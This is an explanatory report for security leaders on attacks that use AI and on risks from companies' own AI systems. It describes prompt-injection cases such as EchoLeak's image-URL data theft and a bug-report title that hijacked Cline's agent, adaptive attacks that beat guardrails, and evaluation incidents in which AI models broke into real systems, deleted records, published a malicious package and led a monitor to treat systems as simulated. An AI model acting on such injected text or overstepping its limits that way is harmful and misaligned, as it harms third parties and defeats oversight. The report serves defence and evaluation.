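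A weaker objection, made in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, is that a few successes in dozens of attempts don't amount to a dangerous new ability. But the targets included major technology companies and government agencies, and each attempt took so little human time that the attacker didn't need a high success rate. Nobody in the dispute had a figure for what a human team would have achieved for the same money.

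### What the autumn of 2026 added

A year later, the doubts about whether agents can do this are much weaker, because organisations other than Anthropic report the same thing. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using ARTEX, an openly available AI hacking framework, since at least August, against firms in finance, technology, energy, healthcare and other sectors. The FBI's alert included indicators of compromise, which critics had said Anthropic's report lacked. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that three days later Google described the first case its analysts had seen of attackers fully automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

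Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. It warns that its cases are the most notable ones the company found, not typical misuse.

The most useful account for companies comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell. Its statement of 24 November, reported in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in multiple sectors. The agency says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new, and that the tools give them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But AI agents search exhaustively, work fast, cost little and don't get tired,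 so they can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC believes good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

So Verizon's conclusion about techniques has held up for another year, but machines now do a much larger share of the work. It is still unclear how many attacks this amounts to. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that tracks published reports, lists 289 cases since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI assisted a human in 197 of the 289 and ran the attack by itself in only 25. The site counts only cases that people noticed and wrote up. Comparing its 80 cases for 2025 with Verizon's 22,000 breaches would suggest that AI played a part in well under 1% of them. That is almost certainly too low, because victims usually can't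 tell that an intruder used AI.

### Cloned voices and fake video calls

Impersonation fraud needs separate treatment because breach statistics exclude much of it. If a criminal persuades a clerk to send money but steals no data, Verizon does not count the case as a breach.

The best-known loss was at Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said that all of them were deepfakes. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, but seeing familiar faces on the call was reassuring. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

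One spectacular case doesn't show how common voice cloning is, and the available figures cover impersonation in general, whether or not the voice was synthetic. Pretexting was the entry point for 6% of the breaches in Verizon's data, about the same as the year before, but Verizon notes that it also began a significant number of high-profile ransomware attacks. IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations found that attackers use impersonation in the most damaging breaches, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

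Verizon's press release overstates the other widely quoted number from its report. According to the report, in simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff, the median success rate for phone and text-message lures was 40% higher than for email. If 2% of staff fell for an email, for example, 2.8% would fall for a text. The phone and text figure came from 35 simulated campaigns. The press release presents the result as what real attackers achieve, and its summary says that mobile social engineering success "is up 40%", as if it had risen over time. The report makes neither claim.

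A company can defend against these calls without knowing how many of them use AI. In a call-back check, an employee who receives a request to pay someone or change bank details hangs up and rings the requester on a number the company already has. This works however good the fake is, because the employee never has to judge it. If the Arup employee had checked with head office before the transfers instead of afterwards, the fraud would probably have failed.

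The check can still fail if the attacker controls the real person's phone, or if staff take the number from the suspicious message. A bigger practical danger is that staff will make an exception for an angry senior manager in a hurry, which is who a fraudster will pretend to be. The rule has to cover the chief executive, who has to tell staff that it does. Verizon similarly argues that training staff to spot bad emails doesn't prepare a help desk for a live caller with a good story, and that a business rule about what staff may do on the basis of a call does help.

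### Where the money should go

This evidence supports spending on doing ordinary security work faster. Stolen credentials are still the most common of the main ways into a company when Verizon counts every stage of a breach. Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) is therefore a high priority, as is finding forgotten accounts, exposed keys and unprotected connections before an agent does. Patching is also a high priority, because exploiting a vulnerability is now the most common first step in a breach.

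Faster response is also worth paying for. The NCSC says current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. Detection helps only if someone responds in time. In one case from Anthropic's September report, an intruder started with a single stolen token, a digital key that grants access, and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If nobody at a company checks alerts between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., its tools could detect such an attack overnight and the intruder could still gain full control before anyone responded.

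Some old controls are losing value. The same report describes a Russian-speaking spying group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products began to recognise it. Software that detects known malicious files is a weaker defence against such a group. Restricting what each account can reach still helps, because it limits the damage whatever the malware looks like.

The evidence gives little reason to buy a product because it stops "AI-powered attacks". A seller who uses that phrase should be able to name an attack that the company's existing controls would stop if a person ran it but not if an agent did. Some sellers can, usually because the agent works faster. Evidence from the Verizon study and the NCSC weighs against the claim that AI has invented new kinds of attack.

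The case for AI systems that defend a network by themselves is less settled. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that defenders must adopt them or risk falling behind, and Google announced such a product alongside its November report. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A small trial is reasonable for a company that already has the basics in place. A company that still approves payments on the strength of a single phone call, or protects its administrators with passwords alone, has cheaper fixes to make first, with better evidence behind them.

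## Which of a company's own AI systems put it at risk?

A company that patches quickly and calls back to confirm payment requests has dealt with much of the risk from attackers who use AI. Its own AI systems are a separate risk, because outsiders may be able to give them instructions. Two systems that run on the same model can carry very different risks, depending on what each can read and do.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

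The developer of the assistant that screens job applications writes an instruction ("score this CV against the job requirements"). The software pastes a candidate's CV underneath and sends both to a language model as one piece of text. The model writes its answer by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV, it reaches the model in the same way as the developer's instruction, so the model may act on it.

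Web developers had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page and the database runs it. They solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (Britain's NCSC, December 2025) that developers shouldn't expect the same cure for prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model handles both the same way, by predicting the next token.

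Developers can still train a model to rank instructions above anything in the data, label outside text as data, or try to detect attacks before the model reads them. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have. They help by making attacks fail more often, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to work. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

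He suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. If a model will always be open to confusion, it makes sense to limit what it can do, and to enforce the limit with ordinary software instead of another model. The CV assistant can't email anybody if its developer never gave it an email function, whatever a candidate writes. David C adds that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use of a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

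### Three conditions for stealing data

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a quick test for sorting AI systems. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains, an attacker can easily steal data through a system that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an outsider could have supplied
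- a way to send information out

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. A stranger has no way to instruct an assistant that reads payroll records but never sees outside text, and there is nothing to steal from one that reads the web and posts publicly but has no private data.

Companies most easily miss the ways an agent can send data out. Email is an obvious one, but loading an image also works, because the web address in the request can contain stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found this weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data could take out. A customer who connects several vendors' tools to one agent gets no such help, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

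The test covers data theft, but attackers may want something else. The rigged CV spoils a shortlist without sending any data out, and an instruction to delete files can do damage even if the system has no access to private data. A question based on David C's article is therefore worth adding: what is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools?

### Four common systems

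Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. In his post *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, published by January 2026, he says such attacks won't be a concern in 99% of cases because of the kinds of system companies usually deploy. The table applies Willison's conditions to four of those kinds.

| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
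|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with no tools | None, unless someone put secrets in its instructions | Yes, from every visitor | Only the reply to that visitor |
| Document search for staff | Yes | Only if outsiders' documents or emails are included | Only if answers can load or link to outside addresses |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | The code it works on | Yes, if it reads the web, public bug reports or downloaded software | None, if the sandbox blocks the internet |
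| Email agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Schulhoff is largely right about the public chatbot. A visitor who tricks it into writing something vile embarrasses the company but doesn't reach anyone else's data, and could have got the same text from another public model. Willison calls this jailbreaking and distinguishes it from prompt injection. The main precaution is to keep passwords and confidential facts out of the chatbot's instructions, because visitors may be able to extract them.

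Schulhoff also sees no problem with document search if the company sets permissions properly, so that a junior employee's search can't return the board's minutes. That is reasonable if every document comes from inside the company. But many of these tools also search incoming email, so anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the model.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found such a weakness, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. Copilot could read everything the employee could read. An attacker sent the employee an email with instructions hidden in ordinary business language. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question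 and it retrieved that email along with internal documents, the instructions led it to put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection. It would have flagged a crude command to ignore previous instructions, but it missed this email, which read like a request to a human colleague. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but missed those written in a less common format. A third defence allowed images only from approved addresses, and the researchers got round it through an approved Microsoft service that fetched pages from elsewhere. So a company could have ticked off all three controls and still been exposed.

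Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a severe flaw, on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. The known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations, and Willison's list has similar findings from earlier years, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product.

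Customers had nothing to install and could not repair Copilot themselves, but they did control how much data an attack could have taken. If every employee could open every folder on the company's shared drive, one email to any of them could have exposed the whole drive. Cutting back those permissions is tedious, but it would also limit what an intruder with a stolen password could reach, so it is worth doing even if nobody ever attacks the assistant.

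### A coding agent that strangers could instruct

Schulhoff considers agents that write and run code safe if they work in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and have no access to external data. Cutting off external data is hard because programmers constantly use other people's software and documentation.

Cline, whose AI coding tool has about five million installations, ran an agent that met neither requirement. From 21 December 2025, the agent sorted bug reports on Cline's public GitHub project, where anyone with an account can file one, and it could run commands. Khan (2026) showed in *Clinejection* that a bug report with instructions in its title would make the agent run an attacker's code.

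The agent shared a temporary file store with the job that published new versions of Cline's software overnight. An attacker could tamper with the store to reach that job and steal the release credentials. A security leader who checked only the agent's own permissions would have missed this, because Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions and the only secret it could access directly was a key for the AI service. The check has to include every system that relies on something the agent can change.

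Khan reported the problem on 1 January and got no useful response in over five weeks, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed an AI agent called OpenClaw. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the token's theft to instructions in the title of a bug report.

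The victims were lucky that the attacker changed nothing else in the program. Developers' machines often hold passwords and source code, and the same access could have delivered software to steal them. Khan recommended ordinary remedies, such as taking away the agent's ability to run commands and keeping the release job away from shared files, but did not recommend a filter for bug reports.

### The email agent

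An agent that reads and sends email meets all three of Willison's conditions by design. Schulhoff also considers it dangerous. In his example, a user asks the agent to read the day's messages and forward the operational ones to a chief of staff, but one of those messages contains an instruction to forward everything to an attacker.

Companies can keep much of the convenience and remove most of the danger. If the agent writes drafts and a person presses send, a hijacked agent can't send anything by itself, although people who approve fifty drafts a day will eventually stop reading them. A safer option is for ordinary software to restrict the addresses the agent can write to. In Schulhoff's example, the agent could write only to the chief of staff. A malicious email could then make the agent send the chief of staff the wrong message, but couldn't make it send anything to a stranger. The software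 also has to block outside images and links, or the agent can leak data without sending an email.

Schulhoff doubts that most engineering teams have the time or skill to set permissions this finely. He may be right about a general assistant that takes on any task its user gives it, but an agent with one job may need only a short list of permitted recipients. David C recommends a general rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do.

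That rule makes an assistant much less useful, because it can't look up an order while reading a customer's complaint. Some companies will therefore accept the risk. They should at least log what the assistant does and investigate failed actions, since David C expects attackers to need several tries before they find wording that works.

### Are 99% of deployments safe?

Schulhoff doesn't say how he arrived at 99%, which seems to be a rough judgement. Evidence from the public web partly supports him. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional internet scans for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages. The rate in their main source, a public web archive, was about eight pages per million.

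Most of these instructions were not attempts to steal anything. The most common told the model to return random numbers. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues tested such instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

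In April 2026 Google reported a similar search, which mostly found pranks, experiments and attempts to influence AI recommendations. It found few attempts at data theft, and those were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a small base.

Both searches looked for known phrases, so they would probably have missed an email like EchoLeak's, and neither covered private inboxes. The 8% figure comes from general-purpose text aimed at any AI system that happened to read it. When Khan wrote instructions for one particular agent, they worked in every test he ran on a copy of Cline's project, with a far more capable model. The low rates are reassuring about stray web pages but not about an attacker who has picked a target. Criminals seem interested in targeted attacks. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the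 security company Proofpoint has seen prompt-injection tools for sale on closed forums, from about $150 a month.

Schulhoff also wrote that nobody had yet seen a really damaging case. The Cline attack followed within weeks. It partly fits his argument, because he blames most such weaknesses on poor permissions and missing sandboxes, and Cline had both problems. EchoLeak is stronger evidence against him, since Copilot resembled the document search tools he considers safe. He expects more harm as companies deploy more capable agents, so even if his 99% figure was right when he wrote it, it won't stay right. His way of sorting systems by what they can do is more useful than the percentage, because a company with 199 harmless chatbots and one unrestricted email agent would fit the 99% figure and still have a serious problem.

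### The flaws attackers use in AI software

Attackers can also break into the software around a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the group counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software, more than 1,500 of which became public in 2026. About half of the 2026 total (782, according to Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) were in agent orchestration tools, which connect models to data and other software and run the steps of a task. Another 212 were in the software that runs models and answers requests to them.

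Google could confirm attacks on only a handful of the flaws. One was in LiteLLM, which passes a company's requests to different AI services, and it let attackers take over the machine and steal keys. Two were in Langflow, a tool for building agents, and let attackers write files or run code on the machine. Forkast describes another Langflow flaw, which let a logged-in user run someone else's workflows. The security company Sysdig saw attackers using it from 25 June 2026 to collect AI keys and cloud credentials, and CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 7 July.

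Web software has had these kinds of flaws for decades. About 50 of the 212 came from interfaces that never check who is calling, or from servers that an outsider can trick into making requests. Attackers can also use prompt injection to reach the parts of an orchestration tool that run code, but a company can remove much of the danger by requiring a login, taking the tool off the public internet and installing updates.

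A headline about 1,500 AI vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to a particular company's risk. If "a handful" means five, attackers have used about one in 415 of the flaws in AI software, compared with one in 431 of all software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. This rough comparison gives no sign that attackers prefer AI software, though they may still get to the newer flaws. A security leader should find out whether anyone in the company runs Langflow, LiteLLM or something similar, perhaps left over from a trial the IT department wasn't told about, and whether outsiders can reach it.

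Attackers often want the keys to a company's AI services. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports several 2026 incidents in which intruders used a victim's paid access to AI models. Criminals also resell this access. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. A spending limit on each key would cap the loss and, unlike most AI controls, is easy to test.

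### When no attacker is involved

An agent can also do damage while trying to follow its owner's instructions, even if it never reads anything from an outsider. The most alarming examples come from AI companies' own security tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one, as the first section described. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

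In Anthropic's cases, the models were doing exercises, built by an outside partner, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

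Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the cases and attributed them mainly to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

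None of this suggests that an AI office assistant will start hacking the company's suppliers. Anthropic had told these models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards in its released products. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says its filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

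The failed isolation is more relevant to ordinary companies. Everyone involved believed the models had no internet access, but nobody had checked. A company that wants to keep an agent away from its live customer database should try to reach the database from the agent's environment. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions helps but is not enough. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

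Working isolation wouldn't cover every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the institute's testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Many useful agents need the internet, so companies have to restrict which sites and accounts those agents can use. Anyone monitoring an agent should also look at what it does before reading its explanation. One of Anthropic's newer monitors relies on the model's written reasoning and would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

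Ordinary companies are more likely to see less dramatic incidents. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* reports two found by NordLayer, whose product monitors how staff use AI. In one, an engineer had an AI coding assistant review some software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file containing an access token as well as live passwords. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant collected every setting stored on the computer and exposed more passwords. The company could have prevented most of this by keeping the token in its own file and the live passwords off that computer.

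The other incident began with an employee who wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's internal documentation system. The official connection blocked it. The employee asked whether a personal access token would work instead, and it did. To keep AI tools out of those pages, the company also has to control who can create such tokens.

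## Do AI guardrails and red-team tests do what their sellers say?

A company that finds one of its AI systems exposed will soon hear from firms that sell protection, most of which offer guardrails, automated red teaming or both. According to Schulhoff, some promise that their guardrail catches 99% of attacks. As the earlier example of two sellers showed, a poor guardrail can also reach 99% if nobody changes the attacks after it has blocked the first few.

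### Twelve defences, retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, and let the attackers change their attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team included Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The team's automated attacks work by trial and error. In the kind they used most, a language model writes a batch of candidate attacks, the software tries them on the defended system, and a second model scores how close each one came to the attacker's goal. The first model then uses the scores to write the next batch. The software makes up to 800 tries for each goal. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

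| Kind of defence | How it is supposed to work | Goals the automated attacks reached |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (3 defences) | Extra wording tells the model which text to trust, or reminds it of its task | Over 95% |
| Training (3) | The developer trains the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model flags suspicious text | 90% or more for three, 71% for the fourth |
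| Hidden checks (2) | The system runs a secret test that an attack should disturb | 76% to 95% for one; the attack also beat the other, measured differently |

The contestants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the software attacked, while the software succeeded in 69%. Most of the contestants' individual attempts failed, though. When a hidden check called MELON protected a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without it. A seller could truthfully say that such a defence stops 99.6% of attempts, even though somebody got through. On five of the six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, than without it, so the filter did not visibly hinder human attackers.

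These attackers had more help than a criminal usually gets. The software received the filter's confidence score after each try, and the contestants could watch the agent at work. Somebody who emails a company's assistant normally sees neither. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, so their 90% is not the chance that an attack on a particular company will succeed. But an attacker may be able to rent the same commercial filter, practise on it in private, and send the company only the version that gets past it.

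### Why a fixed test flatters the product

Most of the original tests used fixed lists of attacks that had worked on some earlier system and weren't written to get past the new defence. Developers also tend to train or tune their defences on similar examples, so the tests partly measure how well a defence recognises what it has already seen. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

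A filter can also look effective because the model behind it already resists the test attacks. In the same study, the standard attack from a public test set never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, but the adaptive attack achieved 75% of its goals. A seller could therefore have put a filter that did nothing in front of GPT-5 Mini and reported that no attack in the standard test succeeded.

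A fixed list of well-known attacks is still useful for testing. A filter that misses them is certainly bad, and rerunning the list after every update shows whether the update broke something, but passing the test doesn't show that the filter is good.

Research in 2026 kept finding that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a set of defences on two small open models. On one model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to defences that judge each piece of text by itself without checking whether the agent is still doing what its user wanted, and it proposes a defence based on that check. In November, *Scaling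 Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported breaking 6 of the 80 scenarios that Nasr's team had used, with at most 25 tries at each.

Long tests matter as well as adaptive ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. After 25 rounds, several defences had leaked fragments but none had failed completely. With more rounds, they did. An input filter held for 39 rounds, and the best arrangement of written instructions held for 277. Each time, the attacker got almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything in a single round, so a test that ended just before that round would have found almost nothing.

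One defence, an ordinary program that blocked any answer containing text from the chatbot's instructions, recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Persuading the model made no difference, because the model didn't decide what to block. The result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers' scoring searched for the same text word for word. Both the filter and the scoring would have missed a secret given away in altered form.

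The paper's summary says that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but its results are slightly better than that. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output check, the chatbot leaked fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never a secret. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems, and the paper recommends those tools.

### A million prompts and a hundred attacks

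Sellers usually quote the share of attacks that a filter catches. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it blocks, can matter more because nearly all prompts in most companies are harmless.

Suppose a company's AI systems receive a million prompts in a month and 100 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 91% of attacks will catch 91. If it flags 0.6% of harmless prompts, it will raise about 6,000 false alarms, and only one alert in 67 will be real. If it flags 13.1%, it will raise about 131,000 false alarms, and roughly one alert in 1,400 will be real.

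If somebody needs five minutes to check each alert, 6,000 alerts will take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. The 131,000 would take about six years. Most companies would instead let the filter block the prompts automatically, and some people would have reasonable requests refused.

These are measured rates from *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Unit 42 sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones to the built-in filters of three cloud platforms, which it didn't name. The last two columns apply these rates to the million prompts above.

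| Platform | Attacks caught (of 123) | False alarms (of 1,000) | Attacks caught (of 100) | False alarms (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 53 | About 1,000 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 91 | About 6,000 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 93 | About 131,000 |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms, so a buyer who compared only the number of attacks caught would have picked the worse product.

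A company shouldn't assume these rates apply to its own systems. Unit 42 finished the tests before 10 March 2025 and set every filter to its strictest level. It used a fixed list of jailbreaks, the kind of test that makes a filter look better than it is. The results are also slightly inconsistent, because Unit 42 says elsewhere that Platform 1 missed 51 attacks, which leaves seven of the 123 unaccounted for.

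The mix of harmless prompts matters even more. All six of Platform 2's false alarms were requests to review computer code, and 95 of Platform 3's 131 were maths questions. If a quarter of the harmless prompts had been about code, Platform 2's false alarm rate on code would have been 2.4%. A company of programmers could expect about 24,000 false alarms in a million prompts, instead of the 6,000 implied by the overall rate.

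Unit 42 also found that the model behind the filters, which was the same on all three platforms, refused 109 of the 123 malicious requests by itself. That left at most 14 for a filter to prevent. None of the 11 attacks that got past Platform 2's input filter produced a harmful answer. So Platform 2 did block 91% of attacks, but that figure is a poor measure of how much harm it prevented. A buyer needs to know how many attacks succeed with and without the filter.

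False alarms can do more damage to an agent than to a chatbot, because an agent may read a dozen emails during one task and a single false alarm can stop the task. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no filter. With each of the four filters in turn, it completed 72%, 59%, 39% and 39%. The filter that resisted attacks best was one of the two at 39%. The researchers hadn't tuned the filters, so a customer who did might lose less work but would probably also catch fewer attacks.

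### A hundred tries at a 99% filter

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one attack through, and one may be enough.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. In real attacks they aren't, so the true chance can be lower or higher than 63%. An attacker who sends the same email 100 times to a filter that always gives the same answer has made only one try, and the chance stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than 63%. If the filter has a blind spot, such as a language its maker never tested, someone who writes in that language may succeed nearly every time.

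*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, would have predicted 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Probably some targets are easy and fall early, while others resist almost everything. A buyer can't work out the hundred-attempt figure from the one-attempt figure, and has to ask for both.

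A company can also limit the number of tries. If it locks an account after five blocked prompts, an attacker's chance of getting past the 99% filter falls from 63% to about 5%. This works against a logged-in user, but it does much less against a stranger who can send each email from a new address.

### Should a company buy a guardrail at all?

Schulhoff would say no. He describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculation. A worried security leader calls an AI security firm, which runs its automated red-teaming tool on the company's chatbot. The tool gets the chatbot to give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. The firm then offers the alarmed security leader a guardrail that it says will catch almost everything.

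All current language models are open to these attacks, so an automated tool will always find something. A company therefore can't learn from the test whether its own system is unusually risky or whether the guardrail would help. Schulhoff adds that such a firm's tool would also break the firm's own guardrail, so a buyer could reasonably ask to see the results of that test in a sales meeting.

One of his weaker arguments is that a filter that stops 99% of prompts still lets through more than anyone could count, because the number of possible prompts has a million zeroes. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the useful measure is how much work a capable attacker needs. Nasr's software typically needed 13 tries to succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no filter and between 21 and 46 with one, counting only the attacks that eventually worked. The filters did add work, but a program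 can easily make 46 tries.

Schulhoff also says that guardrails don't discourage attackers, because people in his contests kept going until they got through. But they were competing for prizes of up to $8,000, and a thief who can choose among thousands of companies may well give up sooner. Schulhoff sells training courses and human red-teaming, so he too gains if companies stop trusting the software.

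Defenders of guardrails can make a reasonable case. Many attacks are crude, as the searches of the public web showed, and filters are good at stopping crude attacks. In a simulation, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that a filter combined with labels on outside text cut the success rate of single attempts from 62.8% to 6.6%. Against an attacker with 25 adaptive tries, however, the filters did no better than no defence, partly because the simulation assumes that filters weaken as the tries add up. Nasr and colleagues likewise call such filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defence.

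A filter also produces a record. Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* argues that a company with its own guardrails can tell whether a blocked user gave up or kept trying. Netskope has a commercial interest in this argument, but the information is useful, since a user who has rephrased a forbidden request 30 times is worth contacting. However, in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, who runs the AI security testing firm Mindgard, warns that guardrails can fail silently, so the log may omit the attacks that worked. A company can also log its AI systems' activity without buying a filter.

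The best argument for a filter is that it adds protection on top of firm limits on what the system may do. In the simulation, the researchers scored the worst action the attacker achieved from 0 to 10. Against the adaptive attacker, the average was 6.69 with filters alone, the same as with no defence, and 0.23 with fixed rules on the agent's actions. Adding filters to the rules didn't improve the worst case, but it reduced minor incidents by cutting the success rate of single attempts to 0.3%. It also meant that 4.5% of legitimate tasks were lost.

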